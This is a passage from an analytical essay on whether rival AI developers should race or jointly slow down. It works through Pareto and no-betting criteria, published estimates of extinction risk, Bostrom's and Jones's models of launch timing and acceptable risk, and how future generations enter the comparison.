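The method is less decisive when the two sides disagree about the danger. A's estimate of 5% and B's of 2% average 3.5%, and at that risk racing is worth slightly more to each side than restraint. Restraint is better only if A's estimate gets more than about 62% of the weight, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights. When one side is the clear favorite, both sides agree on the probabilities, and the only question is how to weigh A's loss against B's gain.

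### Distinguishing a bet from a shared gain

Economists want to reject only some deals between people who disagree. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two examples. In the first, Ann and Bill bet on whether the price of oil will exceed $100, because she puts the chance at two-thirds and he puts it at one-third. No single probability would make the bet attractive to both. In the second, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%, but he will still put up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. This deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would also want it if he were as hopeful as she is.

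Their no-betting criterion therefore requires that everyone affected prefer the change according to their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that, if they all held it, would lead all of them to prefer the change.

A race between the two optimists looks like Ann and Bill's bet, but it passes the test. If both sides thought the odds were even and the risk was 2%, each would expect to gain 1.9 from racing. Neither side believes the risk is 2%, but the test allows a shared belief that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defended allowing this by arguing that once some people are clearly wrong, they may all be wrong, even about things they agree on.

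The race passes because the winner gains more than the loser loses, so a safe race creates a surplus to share. If L were 10 instead of 2, each optimist would still expect to gain 0.7 by racing, but no shared belief could make the race attractive to both, so it would be a pure bet, like the duel. That result is fragile because adding a new state of the world can reverse a verdict, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledged. Their example was a state in which one option brings everyone eternal bliss. Many people seriously expect AI to bring something close to that. If the model includes an outcome in which the loser shares in great abundance, a belief in that outcome is enough for the race to pass.

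Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong propose a rival criterion, discussed by Gilboa and colleagues, that considers only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them. One version ranks one option above another only if its total payoff is higher under every such belief. The optimists' estimate of the risk then stays at 5%, and restraint ranks higher. This criterion seems better suited to the AI race, where somebody can always imagine a safe and generous outcome. But when A puts the risk at 5% and B at 2%, restraint is better under A's belief and worse under B's, so neither option ranks above the other.

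The no-betting criterion also doesn't settle that dispute or the case of the clear favorite. In both, one side prefers racing and the other prefers restraint, so neither option meets the criterion's first requirement, that both sides prefer it.

### What laboratory heads and researchers estimate

Actual estimates of the danger differ by much more than the gap between 2% and 5%. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported their remarks alongside estimates by other prominent figures. The next table adds some estimates from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum*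 (2025), and 2023 survey results reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 0.01% | "Doom", not defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
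| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Extinction | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Catastrophe, not defined | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | 46% | "Doom", not defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | Axios |

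With the payoffs used here, the game is a deadlock at LeCun's figure, a prisoner's dilemma at the researchers' median and a stag hunt at their mean. A minority gave very high answers, which pulled the mean far above the median. A planner would use the mean to average everyone's beliefs, or the median to side with the typical researcher. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, one of four similar questions produced a median of 10% instead of 5%.

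The estimates also refer to different events and time spans. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei gave his 25% when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)". His earlier range of 10 to 25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, and the survey question set no time limit.

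None of these figures is exactly the p in the model, which is the risk if the rivals race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. An overall estimate may already include such a response. Someone who thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that the world is 75% likely to stop in time, will report an overall risk of 5%. Anyone who reads that 5% as the risk of racing will underestimate the case for restraint.

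Christiano expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, a conditional forecast that is closer to what the model requires. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess." Asking AI systems doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) questioned 241 models, but they were trained on human writing, so the 10% figure is hardly independent evidence.

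Someone who takes Hinton's remark seriously might give a range, such as 1 to 20%. With even odds, racing is then worth anything from +3.0 to −16.8, and the choice depends on how cautious a person is about uncertainty itself. Gilboa and Samuelson argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their original criterion may be too narrow for people who think this way. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting people's tastes even when everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities.

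The people who would have to agree to a joint slowdown are among those who doubt the danger. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities, Jensen Huang and the US president have all dismissed the fears. If they believe what they say, the current situation resembles the case of disputed danger, but with a much wider gap between the estimates.

### Agreeing on a test instead of a number

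Rivals who disagree about the danger may still agree on what to do if evidence of it appears. Suppose the true risk is either 1% or 9%, and a test can show which before anyone has to decide. Rival A thinks the two are equally likely, so its overall estimate is 5%. Rival B gives the higher figure only a one-in-eight chance, so its estimate is 2%.

| Agreement | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
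| Race whatever the test shows | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Hold back whatever the test shows | 0 | 0 |
| Race only if the test shows the lower risk | +1.5 | +2.6 |

The conditional agreement is Pareto-superior to both alternatives, even though the two sides still disagree about the danger. It also satisfies the no-betting criterion, since both would want it if B shared A's belief. Even with a test that missed half the dangerous cases, both sides would be better off than under either alternative, though A would be only slightly better off than under permanent restraint.

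This supports the July signatories' request for an option to slow down better than any average of their estimates does. But a skeptic has to accept in advance what would count as a warning, and someone who thinks no evidence could show a serious risk has nothing to gain from the test.

### May a planner override the parties' beliefs?

A government can impose restraint on companies that would rather race, but nobody can impose it on the United States and China. Their citizens, their allies or a mediator could still question the two governments' confidence.

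The best case for overriding the rivals' judgment starts from the difference between beliefs and tastes. People can have different tastes without anyone being wrong, but two rivals can't each have an 80% chance of winning the same race. Without knowing which rival is wrong, a planner can accept their own estimate of the risk, require only that their chances of winning add up to 100%, and conclude that racing has a negative total value.

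The case is even stronger when other people bear the losses. Gilboa and colleagues could imagine someone defending a person's right to bet on their own beliefs, but not a pension fund's right to bet its members' savings on unusually optimistic beliefs. AI developers would be risking the lives of people who have neither invested with them nor consented to the risk.

A planner may also know more than either party, even when they agree. Mongin imagined two people who each draw a ball from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only their own ball, and an observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who draws a white ball will assume the other drew a black one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer both drew white, so the right answer is "even".

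The same thing could happen with AI risk. Suppose two companies both start with an estimate of 1%, and each privately sees a warning sign that raises it to 5%. If the two signs are independent, the combined evidence puts the risk at about 22%. With the payoffs used here, that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But if both had started at 20% and each had privately seen independent, reassuring evidence that lowered its estimate to 5%, the combined evidence would put the risk at about 1%, and both would do better to race.

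*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a problem with the rule that society should defer to people who agree on the probabilities. The rule can force society to adopt a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. When companies can pool their information themselves, a planner may do more good by removing legal obstacles to sharing safety findings than by substituting its own judgment for theirs.

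The best argument against overriding the two sides is that a planner's probability is also only a belief. Officials can choose the estimate that suits their aims, such as Yampolskiy's if they want to stop AI or LeCun's if they want to win, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which is closer. Two companies that have studied their own systems closely may understand the danger better than a ministry does. A mistaken planner can also make both sides worse off, as happens in this model if the planner imposes restraint when the true risk is only 2%.

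Elected governments also have authority that doesn't depend on getting the probabilities right. Mongin distinguished the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people. Legislators who vote for a treaty or for a race still make a legitimate decision if their reasons contradict each other, but their agreement doesn't prove that everyone will benefit.

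Overriding the parties is easiest to justify with the two optimists, because the planner can use their own estimate of the danger and correct only an arithmetic error. With a clear favorite there is no error to correct, and a planner who imposes restraint is choosing B's interests over A's. When the parties disagree about the danger itself, the planner has to take a side. In this model, each side loses less than 4 by wrongly holding back, however safe AI turns out to be, but 11.6 by wrongly racing if the risk is 15%. This difference favors caution when the high risk estimates are credible, but a planner who relies on it still has to explain why they are.

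## What delay costs people who are alive now

In the payoff model above, a side that wrongly holds back loses less than 4 points, compared with 100 in a catastrophe. People who want faster development think this badly understates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If a sufficiently capable AI could prevent all those deaths, more than 120 million people would die because of a joint two-year slowdown.

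Bostrom works out this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Much of his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, but here he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people who already exist count. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people.

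### A risky operation

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette stays healthy. He prefers to compare it to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die of the disease without it. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

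His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when:

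1,400 × (1 − p) > 40

This holds for any p below 97.1%. The result depends heavily on how much longer and better life would become, and on whether people value distant years as much as near ones. The first three figures in the table are Bostrom's, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Years left after a successful launch | How people value those years | Launching now beats never launching below a risk of |
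|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as years now | 97% |
| 60 | Same as years now | 33% |
| 60 | Each year is twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 | Discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good, discounted by 3% a year | 72% |
| 1,400 | As above, and each extra year adds a little less | 61% |

Discounting matters so much because, at a rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.

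Bostrom told a critic that the model shows only that launching now raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". We can also learn little from the model about a slowdown, because it compares launching now with never launching.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety improves. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which gives an average of 40 years left. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 40%, a year's wait lowers it by 4 percentage points, which is worth more than the 2.5% chance of dying during that year. If the risk is 10%, the wait lowers it by only 1 point and isn't worth it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

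(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With these numbers, the launch point, meaning the risk at which people should accept a launch, is 18.6%. A higher initial risk makes the wait longer but doesn't change the launch point.

The next table gives some of Bostrom's optimal waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
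|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The original gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the reader's figure of 31.4.)

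Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The following table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
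|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus a life twice as good after the launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait here because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be far better, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But with these rates, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because waiting improves people's chance of living to enjoy it.

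The shortest waits in Bostrom's tables depend a good deal on his simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. That rate gives the right average life expectancy but far too many early deaths, because most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model. Using the lower rate in the formula reduces the launch point from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the best wait at an initial risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The change is smaller in the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, where the launch point falls from 25% to 16%.

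### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may also progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months with the finished system, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

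Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up development. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20%, it is then best to build AGI immediately and pause for 16 months before launching it. His formulas imply that the launch comes about four and a half years earlier than it would without the acceleration, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 9.4%.

In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly, so the length of the pause depends on what they find. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner.

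This strategy means not slowing down today, but it makes mutual restraint more important later. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it would lose its lead in a 16-month pause unless its rivals paused too. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period. People who accept his reasoning therefore have reason to want the option that the July signatories asked for. The case for hurrying toward AGI is much weaker if the windfall turns out to be small.

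Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, or push AI development into military programs or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. He writes that for these and other reasons his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

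### The young and the old want different dates

An average hides conflicting interests among the people it covers. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick, poor or miserable people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

His launch formula shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year. A seriously ill person with a death rate of 10% a year should want to launch once the risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should want to wait as long as she stays that healthy and safety keeps improving. If she also expects life to become twice as good and discounts the future by 3% a year, she should want to launch once the risk falls to about 11%.

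At a risk of 30%, a year's delay would improve the young woman's prospects and worsen the patient's, even if both agreed about every probability. So neither launching now nor waiting is Pareto-superior to the other.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have the fewest years left and the poor tend to die earlier than the rich. But this depends on what makes a person badly off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, while living far beyond 70 adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of years that the old have already had. This would make the best launch date significantly later.

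Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether their claim to another thousand years is as strong as a child's claim to reach 70.

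### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has found that the answer depends on whether AI makes people richer or extends their lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the main example, consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI is running, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year.

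The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. Suppose that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), and after T years the expected value of a year of life is:

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

This is highest when T is 40. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold, and the chance that the AI has killed everyone is one in three. Markus Academy (2023), in its summary of a talk by Jones, compares this growth in consumption to the growth of roughly the last 2,000 years.

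If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster. The value of a year of life then starts at 6 and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. The planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of no more than 14% if γ is 2, or 8% if γ is 3.

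Longer lives change the result because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% "to 25 percent or even more", Jones told SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Someone at risk of dying from cancer can reasonably trade that risk for an equal risk from AI, since only the total risk of death matters. This supports Bostrom's main point but narrows it, because the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medical gains. A cautious person who expects AI to bring prosperity without longer lives should accept a risk of only a few percent.

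In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what reducing that risk is worth. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. Jones notes that during Covid-19 the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

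Jones's estimate concerns spending, and people who want both speed and safety could accept it without wanting to slow down. But the same value of $10 million per life can also be used to price delay. If AI would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay would leave the average person with an extra 0.76% risk of dying, a cost of $76,000. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the cost would be $7,600. Lost income matters less, because a slowdown that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth more to the average American than a year's income.

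### Would people accept the gamble?

Häggström, who criticized Amodei's plan as too weak, was also alarmed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the answer to be an obscene version of "what have you been smoking?" rather than 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that such people misunderstand their own interests. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

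Requiring consent settles who may take the risk, but we still have to work out whether taking it would be good for people. A patient, for example, has the right to refuse an operation that would probably prolong her life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly said that the patient makes the final decision but that one can still analyze the trade-offs to inform it.

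Häggström's guess about people's preferences is more damaging, because Bostrom's results depend on how people feel about gambling with their lives. In the version with diminishing value, a person would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about two and a half times as much life. Bostrom bases this degree of caution on health economics studies, but they didn't ask about centuries of life or the death of everyone at once. If a person would take the same coin toss only for ten times as much life, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 61% to 32%, which is still far above the 1% that Häggström expects people to reject.

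Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want beyond their own survival, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that affection among living people roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He conceded that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis.

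Even a modest wish of that kind makes the wait much longer. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. At an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People who wait that long still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in the table, although waiting achieves nothing if safety work makes no progress. People alive now hold this preference, so it counts even for someone who gives no independent weight to people not yet born.

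Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and compared Bostrom's perspective to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one perspective without endorsing it, and that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. Habryka agreed about governments, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

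Häggström called the passage in which Bostrom sets future people aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that policymakers may still act on. The worry is reasonable, since the slogan about harbors is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it. But an analysis limited to people alive now can still be correct, and a policymaker who cares about both living and future people needs to know what the living would lose from delay.

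The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom writes that, for these models, a 20% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 20% of people die. The reader thought that hardly anyone would agree to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and that a gamble with everyone's life is worse because it might leave no one to carry on. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lot may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Those are reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why a gamble that might leave no survivors should be easier to accept.

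### Longer life by other routes

The surgery analogy also assumes no other treatment exists. Several participants in the discussion thought ordinary medical research, helped by AI systems much less capable than superintelligence, might extend lives enough to make waiting safe. One complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough.

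Bostrom agrees that slower aging would matter a great deal. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. In a scenario where AGI is already available and its initial risk is 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to 0.07% a year. At an initial risk of 80%, it would lengthen from 6.3 to 18 years.

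He doubts that the breakthrough will come soon, because longevity research has progressed slowly so far. But even a partial success would reduce what people alive now lose through restraint. If a slowdown applied only to the most capable general-purpose models, developers could still build specialized systems for designing drugs or reading scans, so it would delay only the treatments that need more powerful systems.

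Others raised the possibility of freezing people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that future technology could revive them. If this worked, a person who died during a slowdown might still benefit from superintelligence later, whereas a catastrophe would leave nobody to revive them. Bostrom thought current methods had at least some chance of preserving enough of the brain, but noted that very few people use them.

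The benefits might also reach only some people. Suppose a successful superintelligence gave 1,400 years to the richest 1% and nothing to anyone else. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 53.6 years, and a launch would raise the average only if the risk were below 25%. For the other 99%, any risk would be too high. Bostrom's averages therefore apply to most people only if governments or companies make the treatments widely available.

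Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome. A reader, cousin_it, pointed out that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. That possibility would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so living people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

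### Counting the deaths on both sides

One supporter of faster development replied to the critics that the real mistake is to treat the deaths of living people as unimportant. The supporter called it "a ghastly moral stance" to hold that billions of living people barely matter because far more people might exist later. The supporter also argued that a pause would delay medical progress and so do "grave harm to billions of currently living people", including the critics' own parents.

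A critic answered that people who miss a cure lose a benefit but aren't harmed by those who delayed it. The supporter compared a government that enforces a pause to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The analogy is fair up to a point, since enforced restraint is more than a failure to help. But the operation doesn't endanger everyone else in the city, as AI development might. Whether the loss is called a harm or a missed benefit doesn't affect a comparison of how well people fare, because the patient dies under either description.

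The same supporter admitted that the case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". A catastrophe would kill the same people whose deaths the critics are accused of ignoring, so anyone who counts deaths from delay must also count deaths from a catastrophe.

The next table shows how far the risk must fall during a two-year delay for the average living person to gain. All three columns assume that a successful launch would give everyone another 1,400 years of life. The first column uses Bostrom's figure for the death rate before the launch, and the other two use the actual rate.

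| Risk if the launch is now | Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | Actual death rate (0.76% a year) | Actual rate, with life twice as good after the launch and a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No fall is enough | Below 0.6% | No fall is enough |
| 5% | Below 0.3% | Below 3.7% | Below 0.8% |
| 10% | Below 5.5% | Below 8.8% | Below 6.2% |
| 20% | Below 16.0% | Below 18.9% | Below 16.9% |

At the actual death rate, if only length of life counts, a two-year delay has to lower the risk by a little more than one percentage point to break even. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right and the risk is 10% or more, the average living person probably gains from the delay, even on very optimistic assumptions about medicine. If the risk is 1%, the average person loses more expected years of life than they gain, even if the two-year delay removes the risk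 completely.

For a delay to leave living people worse off on average, several things must therefore be true together:

- Advanced AI would soon lengthen or improve most people's lives a great deal, and its benefits would reach more than a small minority.
- Less capable AI and ordinary research would not bring most of those benefits in the meantime.
- The delay would lower the catastrophe probability by less than the deaths and lost well-being it causes, either because the risk is already small or because people would make poor use of the time.
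- Living people care mainly about their own lives and those of people they know, and would give up little to make humanity's survival more likely.

The third condition is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how much safety a year of restraint would buy.

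## How future generations enter the comparison

Bostrom's calculations for people alive now leave out everyone who will be born later. Counting later generations greatly increases the loss from a catastrophe. It also makes Pareto comparisons much harder, because different people would be born under mutual restraint and under mutual racing.

### Different futures, different people

Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and even an hour's delay usually produces a different person. A policy as large as a slowdown in AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone born under a slowdown would have been born without one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit worked out the consequences and asked how many of his readers could say they would have been born even if nobody had invented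 railways or cars.

Suppose an AI race leaves humanity alive but puts one government in permanent control of everyone. Ben, born into that world in 2090, has a narrow life that is still worth living. A slower path would have led to a freer world with Anna in it instead. Ben can't complain that racing made him worse off, because without it he wouldn't exist, and the same is true of everyone else in his generation. Yet the racers seem to have treated later generations badly. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

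If humanity dies out, neither Anna nor Ben ever exists, and philosophers dispute whether a person can be worse off for never existing.

Economists met the same obstacle when they studied family size. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) write that Pareto efficiency "is not well-defined" when people's choices affect who exists. They use two replacements that Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) proposed in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Jones here is Larry Jones, not Charles). One compares two outcomes only for people who are alive in both. The other includes all potential people, even those who are never born. The table applies both replacements to AI, assuming that a good life is better than never being born.

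| Comparison | Counting only people alive in both outcomes | Counting all potential people |
|---|---|---|
| A slow, safe future and a fast, safe one | Depends almost entirely on people alive now | Neither is superior, since each contains people whom the other lacks |
| Survival and extinction | Depends almost entirely on people alive now | Survival is superior if nobody alive now is worse off |

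If only people alive in both outcomes count, a single patient who needs an early cure can prevent a slowdown from being Pareto-superior. Under this test, it would even be acceptable for a generation to use up everything and have no children, provided that its members preferred to live that way. Counting all potential people gives survival an advantage over extinction, because nobody is born as a result of humanity dying out. But the same patient can still prevent the slowdown from being Pareto-superior, so advocates who appeal to future generations need a view about how much those generations count.

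### What each view implies about a slowdown

If only people who exist now count, the earlier results still hold. To be worthwhile, a two-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by a little more than one percentage point, assuming that superintelligence would give everyone a very long life if it didn't kill them. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the end of the species doesn't make it any worse.

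Wider person-affecting views give some weight to people born later, but differ on how. One version counts everybody who will exist whichever policy the world chooses. Because of non-identity, that adds few people besides children already conceived, so the verdict hardly changes. Another version counts the suffering of anyone who is born, but sees no gain in creating happy people. On this view, the possibility of miserable lives is a reason against a race, but the happy lives that extinction would prevent have no weight. Parfit also considered a version in which a person with a good life has benefited from being born, so extinction counts as a loss for everyone who would have lived.

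On the impersonal view, the welfare of people who might exist later counts in full, whoever they turn out to be. Anna's world is better than Ben's simply because the people in it live better lives. Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time.

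Parfit thought the right theory "will not take a person-affecting form" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*), but he found serious problems with impersonal theories too. The simplest, the total view, adds up everyone's welfare. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This conclusion has little bearing on a slowdown, because someone can reject the total view and still think extinction would destroy something of great value.

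In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh found it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. He also pointed out that people not yet born can't vote, bargain, sue or pay anyone to protect them. So even if they would gain the most from mutual restraint, they could never compensate the patient who loses by it.

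### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom applied the total view to the speed of technology in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before his work on the timing of superintelligence. He first estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about ten trillion stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If it ran human minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

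Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

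A simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that humanity's future would last a billion years if it survives, that each year is equally valuable, and that the years of delay are worth nothing. If a delay of d years raises the chance of survival from S to S + Δ, the expected value goes from S × 1 billion to (S + Δ) × (1 billion − d). The delay is worthwhile when:

d < 1 billion × Δ/(S + Δ)

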